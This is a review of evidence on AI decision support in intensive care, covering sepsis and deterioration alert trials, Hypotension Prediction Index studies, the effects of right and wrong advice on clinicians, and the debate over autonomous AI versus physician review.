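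Liu, who reviewed the trial for the medical research digest JournalFeed, was enthusiastic but advised hospitals to increase ICU capacity before adopting the system. Identifying more patients who need intensive care, and identifying them earlier, will prevent few deaths in a hospital with no free ICU beds.

Unlike other alert systems, CONCERN uses nurses' extra checks on a patient as a signal of risk. If nurses came to rely on the score and made fewer extra checks on patients with a low one, they would remove the signal that could raise it. Over-reliance would then make the score less accurate as well as harming nurses' decisions. A year-long trial might not reveal this, because the nurses were mostly working with habits formed before the software arrived.

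### Trials without a benefit, and two warnings from 2021

Several other trials found no benefit from alerts. In 2012, Hooper and colleagues tested automated sepsis alerts in an ICU. The alerts did not shorten patients' ICU stays or the time to treatment. In 2015, Semler and colleagues tested an electronic sepsis tool in two ICUs, and treatment did not start significantly sooner. Both systems followed fixed rules, so a machine-learning system might have done better, but Semler and colleagues' result was partly due to clinicians making little use of the tool.

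Accurate alerts have also failed to help on general wards. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomized trial by Bailey and colleagues (2013) with 19,116 patients in one hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care. But when the software sent them to the nurse manager in real time, the patients it identified were as likely to die or need intensive care as similar patients in the control group. Since the alerts were accurate, the failure must have come later; perhaps the manager did not pass on the message, the staff already knew the patient was at risk, or the treatment they gave made no difference.

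An alert can also do harm. A randomized trial published in the *BMJ* in 2021 tested alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and found worse outcomes with the alerts in some of the hospitals. The alerts did not use AI, but they prompted the same kind of decisions that an AI alert would. Doctors may have responded by giving fluid or stopping a drug in some patients who would have been better off without the change. Because the difference was confined to some hospitals, it could also be due to chance. The result still undermines the common assumption that an alert can at worst waste a few minutes. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Clinical Decision Support System* (Alfieri, Ancona and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI system for preventing kidney injury in an ICU, but it compared the periods before and after the system's introduction without a control group.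 That design could easily hide this kind of harm or make an unrelated change look like a benefit.

Also in 2021, a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, did poorly in an external validation (a test on patients whose data were not used to develop the model). According to Nguyen and colleagues, this can happen because hospitals differ in their patients and in how staff record data, definitions of sepsis change, and a model may slowly become less accurate as clinical practice changes. They add that a model can produce more false alerts for some groups of patients than for others, and they recommend external validation, separate checks for subgroups and regular recalibration.

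### Automatic calls to the rapid-response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, checked another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, on its own patients before relying on it. The index is a machine-learning score that uses vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. From February 2023, a committee at the group's main hospital examined how often the alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review. After adjusting for oversensitivity, the committee divided the scores into three bands, with a red alert for scores of 60 or more. It also decided to notify the rapid-response team, critical care staff who go to patients in trouble elsewhere in the hospital, instead of the bedside nurse or attending physician.

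Nahass and colleagues (2026) then evaluated the system in 23,132 high-risk patients across 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with a rapid-response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. The study measured changes in what staff did as well as in outcomes, so it is more informative than one that reports only a fall in mortality. Sending the alert straight to a team whose job is to respond removes one of the steps at which Bailey and colleagues' alerts may have failed.

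But nobody randomized the patients, and the hospitals trained staff, added alerts to the electronic record and set up the automatic calls at the same time. The researchers attribute the benefit to the combination. The patients also seem to have differed between the two periods. Adjusting for risk shrank the reduction in the odds of death from 24% in the raw figures to the published 18%, and adjustment can only account for differences that someone recorded.

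The rapid-response calls are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. For every 1,000 high-risk stays, about 122 more had a call after the change and about 45 fewer ended in death, or about 33 fewer after adjustment. If the additional calls had prevented all 33 deaths, the team would have saved about one in four of the additional patients it visited, without sending significantly more of them to intensive care. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway. Staff training, better care in general or unrecorded differences between the patients could account for the rest. The study is much stronger evidence for adopting the whole programme than for any claim about the algorithm.

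*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* gives somewhat better evidence about the same index because it used a regression discontinuity design, comparing patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. These patients are almost equally ill, but only those above the threshold trigger the response, so the threshold works a little like random assignment. Patients just above it were significantly less likely to need an escalation in care. This estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and the sickest patients are far above it.

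### Deaths and delays are not counts of errors

None of these results shows how many mistakes the alerts prevented. A small calculation shows how loosely deaths and errors are linked. Suppose that ICU staff overlook something important in 10% of patients, that each such error raises the patient's risk of death by ten percentage points, and that alerts prevent 30% of the errors. Mortality then falls by

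0.10 × 0.30 × 10 = 0.3 percentage points.

If 20% of patients would have died without the alerts, a trial would need around 280,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction in deaths. A system could therefore prevent nearly a third of serious omissions and still appear to have no effect on survival in a review like Munoz and colleagues'.

The same reasoning makes the fall in mortality of 12.4 percentage points at UCSF harder to believe. Even if every omission error raised the risk of death by 30 percentage points, the algorithm would have had to prevent such an error in about 41% of the patients it monitored.

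Software that clearly improves prescribing can leave mortality almost unchanged. When ICUs replaced paper orders with commercial electronic ordering, prescribing errors fell by 85% and ICU mortality by 12%, but pooled studies found no significant change in hospital mortality. In a randomized trial of prescribing alerts in a general hospital, doctors resolved 38.0% of the problems with the alerts and 33.7% without them, a significant improvement. The median stay was eight days in both groups, and mortality did not differ significantly.

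Researchers measure time to treatment because delays are associated with higher mortality. The trial protocol *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes a study of 5,072 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock, which found a significant association with mortality once antibiotics were 125 minutes late. Antibiotics in the UCSF trial came about 166 minutes earlier, which could have affected mortality. But the association comes from old records, and the patients treated late may have been harder to diagnose or ill in other ways.

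Measuring a delay also requires a starting point. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study at three hospitals in which reviewers agreed in only 36% of cases on when sepsis had begun. An alert might change the recorded starting point by prompting someone to write down a suspicion of sepsis earlier.

Average delay also leaves out the most serious omission errors. A patient who needed antibiotics but never got them has no time to treatment, so she isn't counted in the average. At UCSF, 36 patients in each group received no antibiotics. Most presumably didn't need any, but the published times can't show whether anyone did. Giving antibiotics within ten minutes to a patient without an infection shortens the average delay, even though it is a commission error. Critics of the US sepsis rules, which set strict time limits for care, have raised a similar worry about unnecessary antibiotics.

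To count omission errors, researchers would have to establish which patients needed treatment and when a competent clinician should have recognized that need, then compare this with what the staff did. The design of *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022) would help, because it randomized 305 patients in a Swedish ICU to sepsis alerts or standard care but ran the algorithm silently in the standard-care group as well. The main aim was to test the algorithm's accuracy, but researchers could also use the hidden alerts to measure how often staff recognized sepsis without a warning, how long they took, and how many of the alerts would have given them new information.

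Some trials have outcomes much closer to error. The planned trial by the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup will count medical errors directly. *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2024) describes a study in nine Dutch ICUs that counted high-risk drug combinations. Tailoring the alert system to intensive care reduced the number of these combinations and shortened ICU stays. Not all of these combinations were mistakes, because some patients need both drugs despite the risk. For those patients, the right response to the alert was closer monitoring, which also improved.

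## Predicting low blood pressure: one algorithm in conflicting trials

Alerts for low blood pressure, or hypotension, are easier to study than sepsis alerts. A monitor records blood pressure at every heartbeat and drugs can correct it within minutes, so researchers can quickly see whether a warning made a difference. A sepsis alert can take days to affect patients, and the treatment that follows it usually depends on the hospital's existing practice. Several groups have run randomized trials of the same commercial algorithm, Edwards Lifesciences' Hypotension Prediction Index. Two of the trials, both published in 2020, reached opposite conclusions.

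Most of these trials took place in operating rooms, where an anaesthetist watches one patient throughout. However, *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension* reports that about 60% of the group used to train and initially validate the index came from intensive care.

### How the index works

A thin tube in an artery measures the patient's blood pressure continuously, as a wave that rises and falls with each heartbeat. The software turns 23 features of this wave into a score from 0 to 100 (Sidiropoulou, Tsoumpa and colleagues, 2022, *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*). When the score is high, the mean arterial pressure, which is the average over a heartbeat, is likely to drop below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The warning comes up to about 15 minutes before the drop. The early trials set the alarm at a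 score of 85, and later ones at 80 or 75.

When the alarm sounds, the anaesthetist checks other measurements for the likely reason the pressure is about to fall. She gives fluid if the circulation needs filling, a vasopressor if the blood vessels are too relaxed, or a drug to strengthen the heart if it is pumping weakly. The trials therefore tested the prediction together with a diagnostic guide and an instruction to act while the pressure was still normal.

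### The two trials of 2020

Both trials measured the time-weighted average of hypotension, which combines how far the pressure fell with how long it stayed low:

time-weighted average = (sum of mmHg below 65, minute by minute) / (total minutes monitored)

A patient who spends 20 minutes of a four-hour operation at 60 mmHg scores 5 × 20 / 240 = 0.42 mmHg. Five minutes at 45 mmHg gives the same score, although the two may not be equally dangerous.

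Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*, randomized 68 surgical patients at one Amsterdam hospital. The device was connected to patients in both groups but covered in the control group. Patients whose anaesthetists used the index spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure, compared with 32.7 minutes in the control group. Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues (2020), in *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension*, enrolled 214 surgical patients and found no difference.

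Two later trials agree with the Amsterdam result. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (Tsoumpa and colleagues, 2021) tested the index in 99 patients, and *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* (Lai, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested it in 60. The table gives the median time-weighted averages in mmHg.

| Trial | Patients enrolled or analysed | Standard care | With the index |
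|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 214 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Wijnberge and colleagues | 68 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Tsoumpa and colleagues | 99 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Lai and colleagues | 60 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The four groups treated with the index all had little hypotension, between 0.02 and 0.16. Hypotension varied much more between the groups given standard care. Maheshwari and colleagues' control patients had about as little as the Amsterdam patients treated with the index, so there was little left to prevent. The comparison is rough because the patients and operations differed between trials, but it suggests that the index helps least where anaesthetists already keep blood pressure up.

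### Did the anaesthetists follow the protocol?

The more common explanation is poor compliance. In the trial by Maheshwari and colleagues, clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts. The researchers suggested that the warning may have come too late, that the treatment protocol was too complicated, or that clinicians ignored the alert. When they looked only at episodes in which clinicians had intervened, the index was associated with less hypotension. In the Dutch registry Onderzoek met Mensen, the Amsterdam group's entry for its next trial lists poor compliance as the most likely cause of the negative result.

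That analysis of treated episodes is weak evidence because nobody randomized the decision to intervene. An anaesthetist has more time to respond when blood pressure falls slowly than when it drops suddenly, and a slow fall is probably easier to correct whether or not software predicted it.

Compliance also can't explain the whole gap between the trials. In Amsterdam, the median with the index was 77% lower than the control median. If following half of the alerts gave half of that benefit, the figure for Maheshwari and colleagues' patients should have fallen from 0.14 to about 0.09 mmHg. That difference is equivalent to two or three minutes at 60 mmHg in a four-hour operation. So partial compliance and a low starting level together make the two results much less contradictory than they look.

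*HPI Smart Alerts and Smart Trends to Improve Compliance* (2025), a conference abstract, puts reported compliance with complex protocols of this kind at around 50%. An anaesthetist who doesn't treat is counted as non-compliant whether she under-relied on a correct alert or knew that the surgeon was about to do something that would raise the pressure anyway.

The pooled trials show a clear average effect on blood pressure, but the effect varies between trials. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that the index shortened hypotension by an average of 16 minutes (95% confidence interval 7 to 26). About 90% of the variation between trials came from something other than chance. An earlier meta-analysis, *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods*, found signs of publication bias, meaning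 that small trials with disappointing results may be missing. Edwards's own multicentre trial in surgical patients enrolled 407 people, almost as many as the four trials in the table combined, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists it as terminated.

### Intensive care after heart surgery

The Amsterdam group extended the use of the index to intensive care in HYPE-2, published as *Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning Tool With Treatment Protocol* (2025). The patients were having coronary bypass surgery, in which a heart-lung machine takes over the circulation for part of the operation. The trial covered the parts of the operation before and after the machine was used, then continued in the ICU for up to eight hours while the patient was on a ventilator. Edwards supported the trial.

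In the ICU, nurses followed a flowchart when the score went above 75. This was closer to normal practice than the hourly doses on the simulated ward. The index and flowchart cut the median time-weighted average of hypotension by more than half in the roughly 130 patients analysed.

HYPE-2 is the most relevant of these trials to intensive care, but it covers only the first hours after planned surgery. These patients follow a predictable course, and staff expect their blood pressure to fluctuate. The result may not carry over to patients with septic shock, who may need a vasopressor for days and for whom every extra litre of fluid adds risk. HYPE-2 also compared the whole package with standard care, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the prediction.

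### Is the index more than a blood-pressure alarm?

Critics of the index argue that it predicts little beyond what the current blood pressure already shows, because of the data used to develop it. The software learned from examples of patients whose pressure was about to fall and patients who were stable, but the stable examples came from periods with a mean pressure above 75 mmHg. The data excluded the "grey zone", moments when the pressure was between 65 and 75 mmHg and no hypotension followed.

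Suppose, for example, that 100 patients have a pressure of 72, and 30 of them drop below 65 in the next 15 minutes. The selected data include those 30 and omit the other 70, so every patient in the data with a pressure of 72 goes on to drop below 65. An alarm that goes off below 75 would give no false warnings in these data, but at the bedside it would be wrong about 70 of the 100 patients.

Software trained this way will learn mainly to read the current pressure. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a 2025 review, describes an almost perfect "mirror effect", with the index rising as the pressure falls. In 100 surgical patients, the rank correlation between the two was 0.99 in size. If the ranking is nearly identical, an alarm at a given score is nearly the same as an alarm at a given pressure. The choice of stable examples also affects how good the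 index looks. In a set of ICU recordings, lowering the minimum pressure for a stable period from 75 to 65 mmHg cut the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.82 to 0.31. (This measure is 1 for a perfect alarm and drops when many alerts are false.)

Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024) responded in *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index*. Four of the ten authors worked for Edwards. They acknowledged that the original validation had excluded the grey zone and that algorithms should be judged on data as clinicians meet them. They then reanalysed nine earlier studies with both the original method and one that takes the readings as they come and checks what happened next. The second method is the right way to measure the index's accuracy, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A plain pressure threshold might be just as accurate, and a better test can't change what the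 software learned from the selected data.

Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), from the same Amsterdam hospital as Wijnberge, compared the index directly with pressure thresholds in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*. They measured how much warning each gave the anaesthetist, how many alerts were correct and how many episodes were missed. Another observational study had already found that the index and the current pressure predicted hypotension almost equally well up to 15 minutes ahead.

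Wijnberge and colleagues' patients did have less hypotension. But if the index is nearly a copy of the pressure, the improvement probably came from an early alarm and a protocol for responding to it. In the control group of Lai and colleagues' trial, anaesthetists treated only once the pressure was below 65, so any rule that made them act at 72 would have reduced the hypotension they recorded.

An alarm alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent low blood pressure. In a randomized trial of 1,598 surgical patients, extra alerts when the systolic pressure (the peak of each beat) fell below 80 mmHg reduced neither low blood pressure nor time in hospital. The alerts came after the pressure had dropped, so they only repeated what the anaesthetist could already see on the monitor.

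The index needs to be tested against an equally early pressure alarm. Dutch researchers have designed a trial to do this and published the protocol in 2026 as *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm*. Clinicians will respond either to the index or to a mean pressure of 70 to 75 mmHg. The researchers expect similar results, and if they are right, hospitals could get the benefit from monitors they already own.

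### More treatment, but no fewer injured kidneys

Preventing hypotension is useful only if it protects organs. The largest of the trials to examine this is *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, by Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025). It included 917 patients at 28 hospitals, 27 of them in Spain. All the hospitals had used the index before. When the index rose above 80 and set off an alarm, clinicians gave 250 ml of fluid, a small dose of the vasopressor ephedrine or another drug, depending on the measurements.

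| | With the index | Standard care | Published p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a drug to support the circulation | 89.1% | 76.9% | < 0.001 |
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% | 0.66 |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% | 0.52 |
| Died within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.66 |

The risk of kidney injury was 0.89 times as high with the index, but the confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 1.49, which allows for a large benefit or a large harm. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in the rate of kidney injury from 10% to 5%. Because the rate in the control group was only 7%, the index would have had to lower it to about 3% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few people would expect so large an effect from a few minutes' warning.

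The researchers didn't record how often anaesthetists followed the protocol or how much hypotension the patients had, so the result has at least three possible explanations. Anaesthetists may have ignored many of the alerts, although the extra drugs show that they didn't ignore them all. They may have followed the protocol without reducing hypotension much, especially as 46% of the control patients had another kind of advanced monitoring. Or they may have reduced hypotension without helping the kidneys, because low blood pressure can be a sign of frailty as well as a cause of damage. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues argue against this last explanation by citing a 2017 trial in which blood-pressure targets tailored to each patient reduced organ dysfunction after surgery. A fixed limit of 65 mmHg may be the wrong target for many patients.

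### Omissions counted, unneeded doses not

Minutes of hypotension are a closer measure of omission errors than deaths or days in hospital are, because someone could have acted in most of those minutes. They are still not a count of mistakes, since an anaesthetist may reasonably tolerate a short dip, and a patient with long-standing high blood pressure may come to harm at 70 mmHg.

The corresponding commission error is treating a patient whose pressure would have stayed normal. This is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what a treated patient's pressure would have been without treatment. If the index reaches 85, the anaesthetist gives ephedrine and the pressure stays at 70, the alert may have prevented an episode or may have been false. The patient's record looks the same in both cases, and both count as successes in these trials.

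Observational data give some idea of how common false alerts are. *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* tested the index on recordings from 41 ICU patients with COVID-19. At a threshold of 90, the index had a sensitivity of 91%, 69% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was about four minutes. The median patient had 21 episodes of hypotension, which at these rates would mean roughly 19 correct alerts and nine false ones. The share of false alerts would be larger in patients with less hypotension.

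The trials conflict on whether earlier treatment raises blood pressure too far. Wijnberge and colleagues found no increase in high blood pressure, but Tsoumpa and colleagues did, and their patients also received more phenylephrine, another vasopressor. In the Spanish trial, 12 more patients in every 100 received a drug to support the circulation, and nobody knows how many of them needed it. An unnecessary 5 mg of ephedrine in an operating room probably does little harm, but repeated unnecessary doses of fluid over several days in intensive care could do much more.

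Researchers could use HYPE-2 data to estimate the number of unneeded treatments, because the device also recorded silent alarms in the control group. They would count how often blood pressure fell after an alarm when nobody treated the patient. The estimate would be biased, since clinicians would have treated the patients who looked worst, but it would give some measure of an error that the main results leave out.

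## Why the results differ between tasks, systems and clinicians

The trials of blood-pressure warnings compared the software with standard care, whereas several of the written-case experiments compared right advice with wrong advice. The table lists results from the main studies in percentage points of accuracy unless another unit is shown. "Not separated" means that the published results combine right and wrong advice.

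| Task and study | Who decided | Advice | Compared with | Right advice | Wrong advice | Net effect against unaided baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing, outside intensive care (Lyell) | Medical students | Scripted alerts, half of the sets wrong | Same students without alerts | 59% fewer errors | 87% more errors | 14% more errors |
| Diagnosing respiratory failure (Jabbour, 2023) | Hospital clinicians | Real model, biased in half the cases | Same clinicians unaided | +2.9 | −11.3 | −4.2 |
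| Treating respiratory failure (Jabbour, 2025) | Hospital clinicians | Real predictions, picked because nearly all were wrong | Decisions without AI | Not measured | −12 | Not measured |
| Sepsis doses on a simulated ward (Festor) | ICU physicians | Invented | Own first plan | Stopped 29% of safe doses | Let through 17% of unsafe doses | Not measured |
| Complex sepsis, single recommendation (Sivaraman) | Critical care physicians | Real | Unaided cases | Not separated | Not separated | +9, not significant |
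| Hard published cases (Wu) | Critical care residents | Real language model | Separate unaided group | Not separated | Not separated | +31 |
| Emergency ICU admissions (Huang) | Interns | Real language model | Own first diagnosis | Not separated | Not separated | +11 |
| General diagnosis, outside intensive care (Qazi) | Physicians with AI training | Language model, half altered in one group | Group with unaltered advice | Not measured | 14 lower than with sound advice | Not measured |
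| Mammograms, outside intensive care (Dratsch) | Radiologists | Simulated, 30% wrong | Right against wrong advice | 80–82% correct | 20–46% correct | Not measured |
| Lung ultrasound at the bedside (Nhat) | Non-expert ICU clinicians | Real | Readings without the software | Not separated | Not separated | +25 |
| Pneumothorax on X-rays (Nakamura) | ICU residents and specialists | Real | Own first reading | Not separated | Not separated | Residents' sensitivity +10.5, specialists' specificity +4.7 |
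| Sepsis and deterioration alerts (ten trials) | ICU staff | Real | Mostly standard care | Not measured | Not measured | Errors not measured |
| Low blood pressure, operating room (four trials) | Anaesthetists | Real, with a treatment protocol | Standard care | Not measured | Not measured | From no change to 95% less hypotension |

Only the first two rows give the effects of both right and wrong advice against the same unaided baseline. In both, wrong advice cost more than right advice gained. (In the second row, "right" means an ordinary model that was sometimes mistaken.)

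In every study that measured harm, the researchers deliberately used wrong advice, which they had scripted, altered or selected. When clinicians saw a system's ordinary output, their overall results improved or did not change significantly. Much of the apparent conflict between studies therefore comes from which advice the researchers chose to show. Ordinary output may still do harm, because a net gain can include many decisions that the software made worse, and a team that wants its system adopted may not look hard for them.

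### How often the advice is wrong, and how obviously

In the prescribing experiment, the share of wrong alerts determined whether the students did better or worse than they had unaided. In the complex sepsis cases, Sivaraman and colleagues' physicians did at least as well with the single recommendation as without it, even though the software usually failed to recommend a top-rated plan. One reason is that the expert panel rated at least three plans for every patient as somewhat likely to help, so a recommendation could miss the top rating and still be reasonable treatment. A wrong alert in the prescribing experiment could leave a dangerous drug unflagged, so error rates from the two studies don't describe the same risk.

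Blatant errors should be easier to catch, and ICU physicians stopped 83% of the dangerous doses on the simulated ward. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians accepted the biased scores even though some heatmaps coloured bone instead of lung. Those heatmaps gave a blatantly wrong reason for a believable answer, pneumonia in a patient over 80 who was struggling to breathe. Clinicians may be better at rejecting an answer that contradicts what they know about the patient than a plausible answer that comes with a poor reason.

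These two studies can't establish that, because they differ in too many other ways. The physicians on the simulated ward worked in intensive care, had chosen a dose before they saw the AI's, and had to say whether they would stop it. A proper test would expose the same physicians to both gross and subtle errors under the same conditions.

### Whether the clinician or the software is better alone

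An AI's error rate also means little unless it is compared with the clinician's own. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from medicine and many other fields and were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers measured differences using Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

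The shortfall in combined performance came from tasks in which the AI alone outperformed people alone (*g* = −0.54). When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds. The table lists three results from critical care.

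| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Emergency ICU admissions | 68% | 86% | 79% |
| Hard published cases | 27% | 60% | 58% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Complex sepsis | 47% | 32% | 56% |

The critical care results fit the pattern, but three studies support it only weakly. The gain in sepsis wasn't significant, and the 32% is an estimate of how physicians would have done if they had always followed the recommendation.

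The comparison with "whichever was better alone" is also slightly biased against the combination. The better of two noisy scores is usually partly due to chance, so it overstates true accuracy, especially when people and AI are about equally accurate. This probably explains only a small part of the shortfall.

In a more recent review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone in studies that tested both. The models' help improved clinical documents overall, but factual error rates were still about 26 to 36%, which some studies measured as the share of documents containing errors and others measured differently. The researchers consider the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

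### Could physician review make AI less accurate?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues draw on the same pattern to argue that a physician who reviews AI's work to correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They argue that language models already match or outperform physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease, and that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms the two together.

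*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) blames algorithm aversion and loss of skill. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after being told that the algorithm is more accurate, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

The arithmetic behind the argument is sound. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the physician corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Review raises accuracy only if

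(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s*.

DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer for 86% of the emergency ICU admissions. At that accuracy, a physician who changes 1% of the model's right answers to wrong ones has to correct more than 6% of its errors to make up for it. If the model were right 98% of the time, she would have to correct 49% of its errors.

The clinical evidence is less persuasive. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases and physicians using it scored 76%. The physicians wrote their own prompts and may never have seen an answer as good as the one that scored 92%, so the trial did not test how well they review AI answers. When residents and interns received a complete answer from DeepSeek-R1, residents scored only two points below the model and interns only seven.

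epocrates also points out that nearly all the data come from written cases and simulated tasks, and that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians have to stay in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). His question about what patients want is fair, but it doesn't answer a claim about accuracy.

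Ranji gives a stronger reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Most of the studies score separate steps of care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, and medicine has often improved such steps without making patients better. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. The trial tested clinicians with AI, so it doesn't refute Emanuel and colleagues, who could reply that the clinicians wasted good advice. But it does show that better scores can't replace a trial of AI-only care that measures patient outcomes.

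Counting right answers also gives every error the same weight. If only 2% of dosing advice were unsafe, physicians who behaved as they did on the simulated ward would stop about 17 safe doses for every unsafe one they stopped. That would still be worthwhile if giving an unsafe dose did more than about 17 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. This seems likely when the unsafe dose is ten times the patient's current dose of noradrenaline.

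AI is not always better than physicians in intensive care either, as the complex sepsis cases show. Physicians can also contribute without having the final say. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved language models' diagnoses of complex cases. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from analytica-world, reports that combined human and AI diagnoses were the most accurate because humans and AI make different mistakes.

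### Tasks with a checkable answer

Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Some of the best evidence that AI can help clinicians also comes from imaging, though mostly outside intensive care. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. The 25-point gain in lung ultrasound fits this pattern.

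The review contrasts these gains with open-ended diagnosis, for which it relies only on the trial in which GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by two points. This overstates the difference, because other randomized experiments with language models found clear gains, including the 31-point gain among critical care residents.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, people who chose among fixed options with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.27). When people produced open-ended content with AI, they did slightly better than that baseline, but the gain was not significant (*g* = 0.19). Writing a diagnosis involves some of both kinds of task.

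Being able to check an answer helps only if the clinician does so and has the skill to do it well. The inexperienced radiologists could look at every mammogram again, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, they were usually wrong too. It's also hard to separate the effects of the task and the software, because imaging programs do one narrow job while language models can be applied to almost any task.

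### Recommendations, options, explanations and alerts

The complex sepsis cases allow the fairest comparison of formats, because the single recommendation and the "options to consider" contained about equally good advice. Physicians did better with the single recommendation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The single recommendation's significant advantage over "options to avoid" is harder to interpret, because those two formats contained different information. Twenty-three physicians who saw "options to avoid" said they would rather be told what to do.

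The format of the advice mattered more in two experiments outside intensive care. In one, biased flags did not sway crisis-line decisions the way biased recommendations did. In the other, citations made physicians much more willing to accept a language model's wrong answers. Neither finding applies directly to sepsis, where physicians could adapt a bad recommendation and the software supplied no citations.

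Explanations made no significant difference across the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that participants had no chance to learn how useful the explanations were. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The table compares the performance of people given AI explanations with that of people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

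| | Hedges' *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback could explain the difference. If a clinician sees a heatmap over the spine, diagnoses pneumonia and then learns that the patient didn't have it, she has a reason to distrust the next such heatmap. Without feedback, she has only a picture that seems to support the diagnosis. But the estimate with feedback is based on 24 results, and no experiment had randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Berger and colleagues say that such experiments are needed before anyone can claim that feedback caused the difference.

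Feedback also has to be informative. The physicians in the Spanish experiments learned each patient's outcome immediately and still believed the AI's meaningless labels. They never saw what would have happened to the same patient if they had made the other choice, and clinicians who treat sepsis or low blood pressure don't see this either.

Besides presenting information differently from the other formats, alerts determine who gets it and when, and they often come with a protocol. When an alert to a nurse manager fails and one to a rapid-response team seems to work, the recipient, timing and protocol may explain the whole difference, regardless of the display.

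### Experience

Less experienced clinicians often gain more when the advice is good, because they have more errors to correct. Junior doctors came close to their seniors in the stroke experiment, and in Tokyo only the residents found significantly more pneumothoraces with the software. But in the Turkish survey, emergency specialists gained at least as much as general practitioners once the coding problem was removed, and among 140 radiologists, years of experience did not predict who would benefit. Experience is only a rough guide to how much a clinician can improve on a particular task, and even specialists can improve a lot if the task is hard enough.

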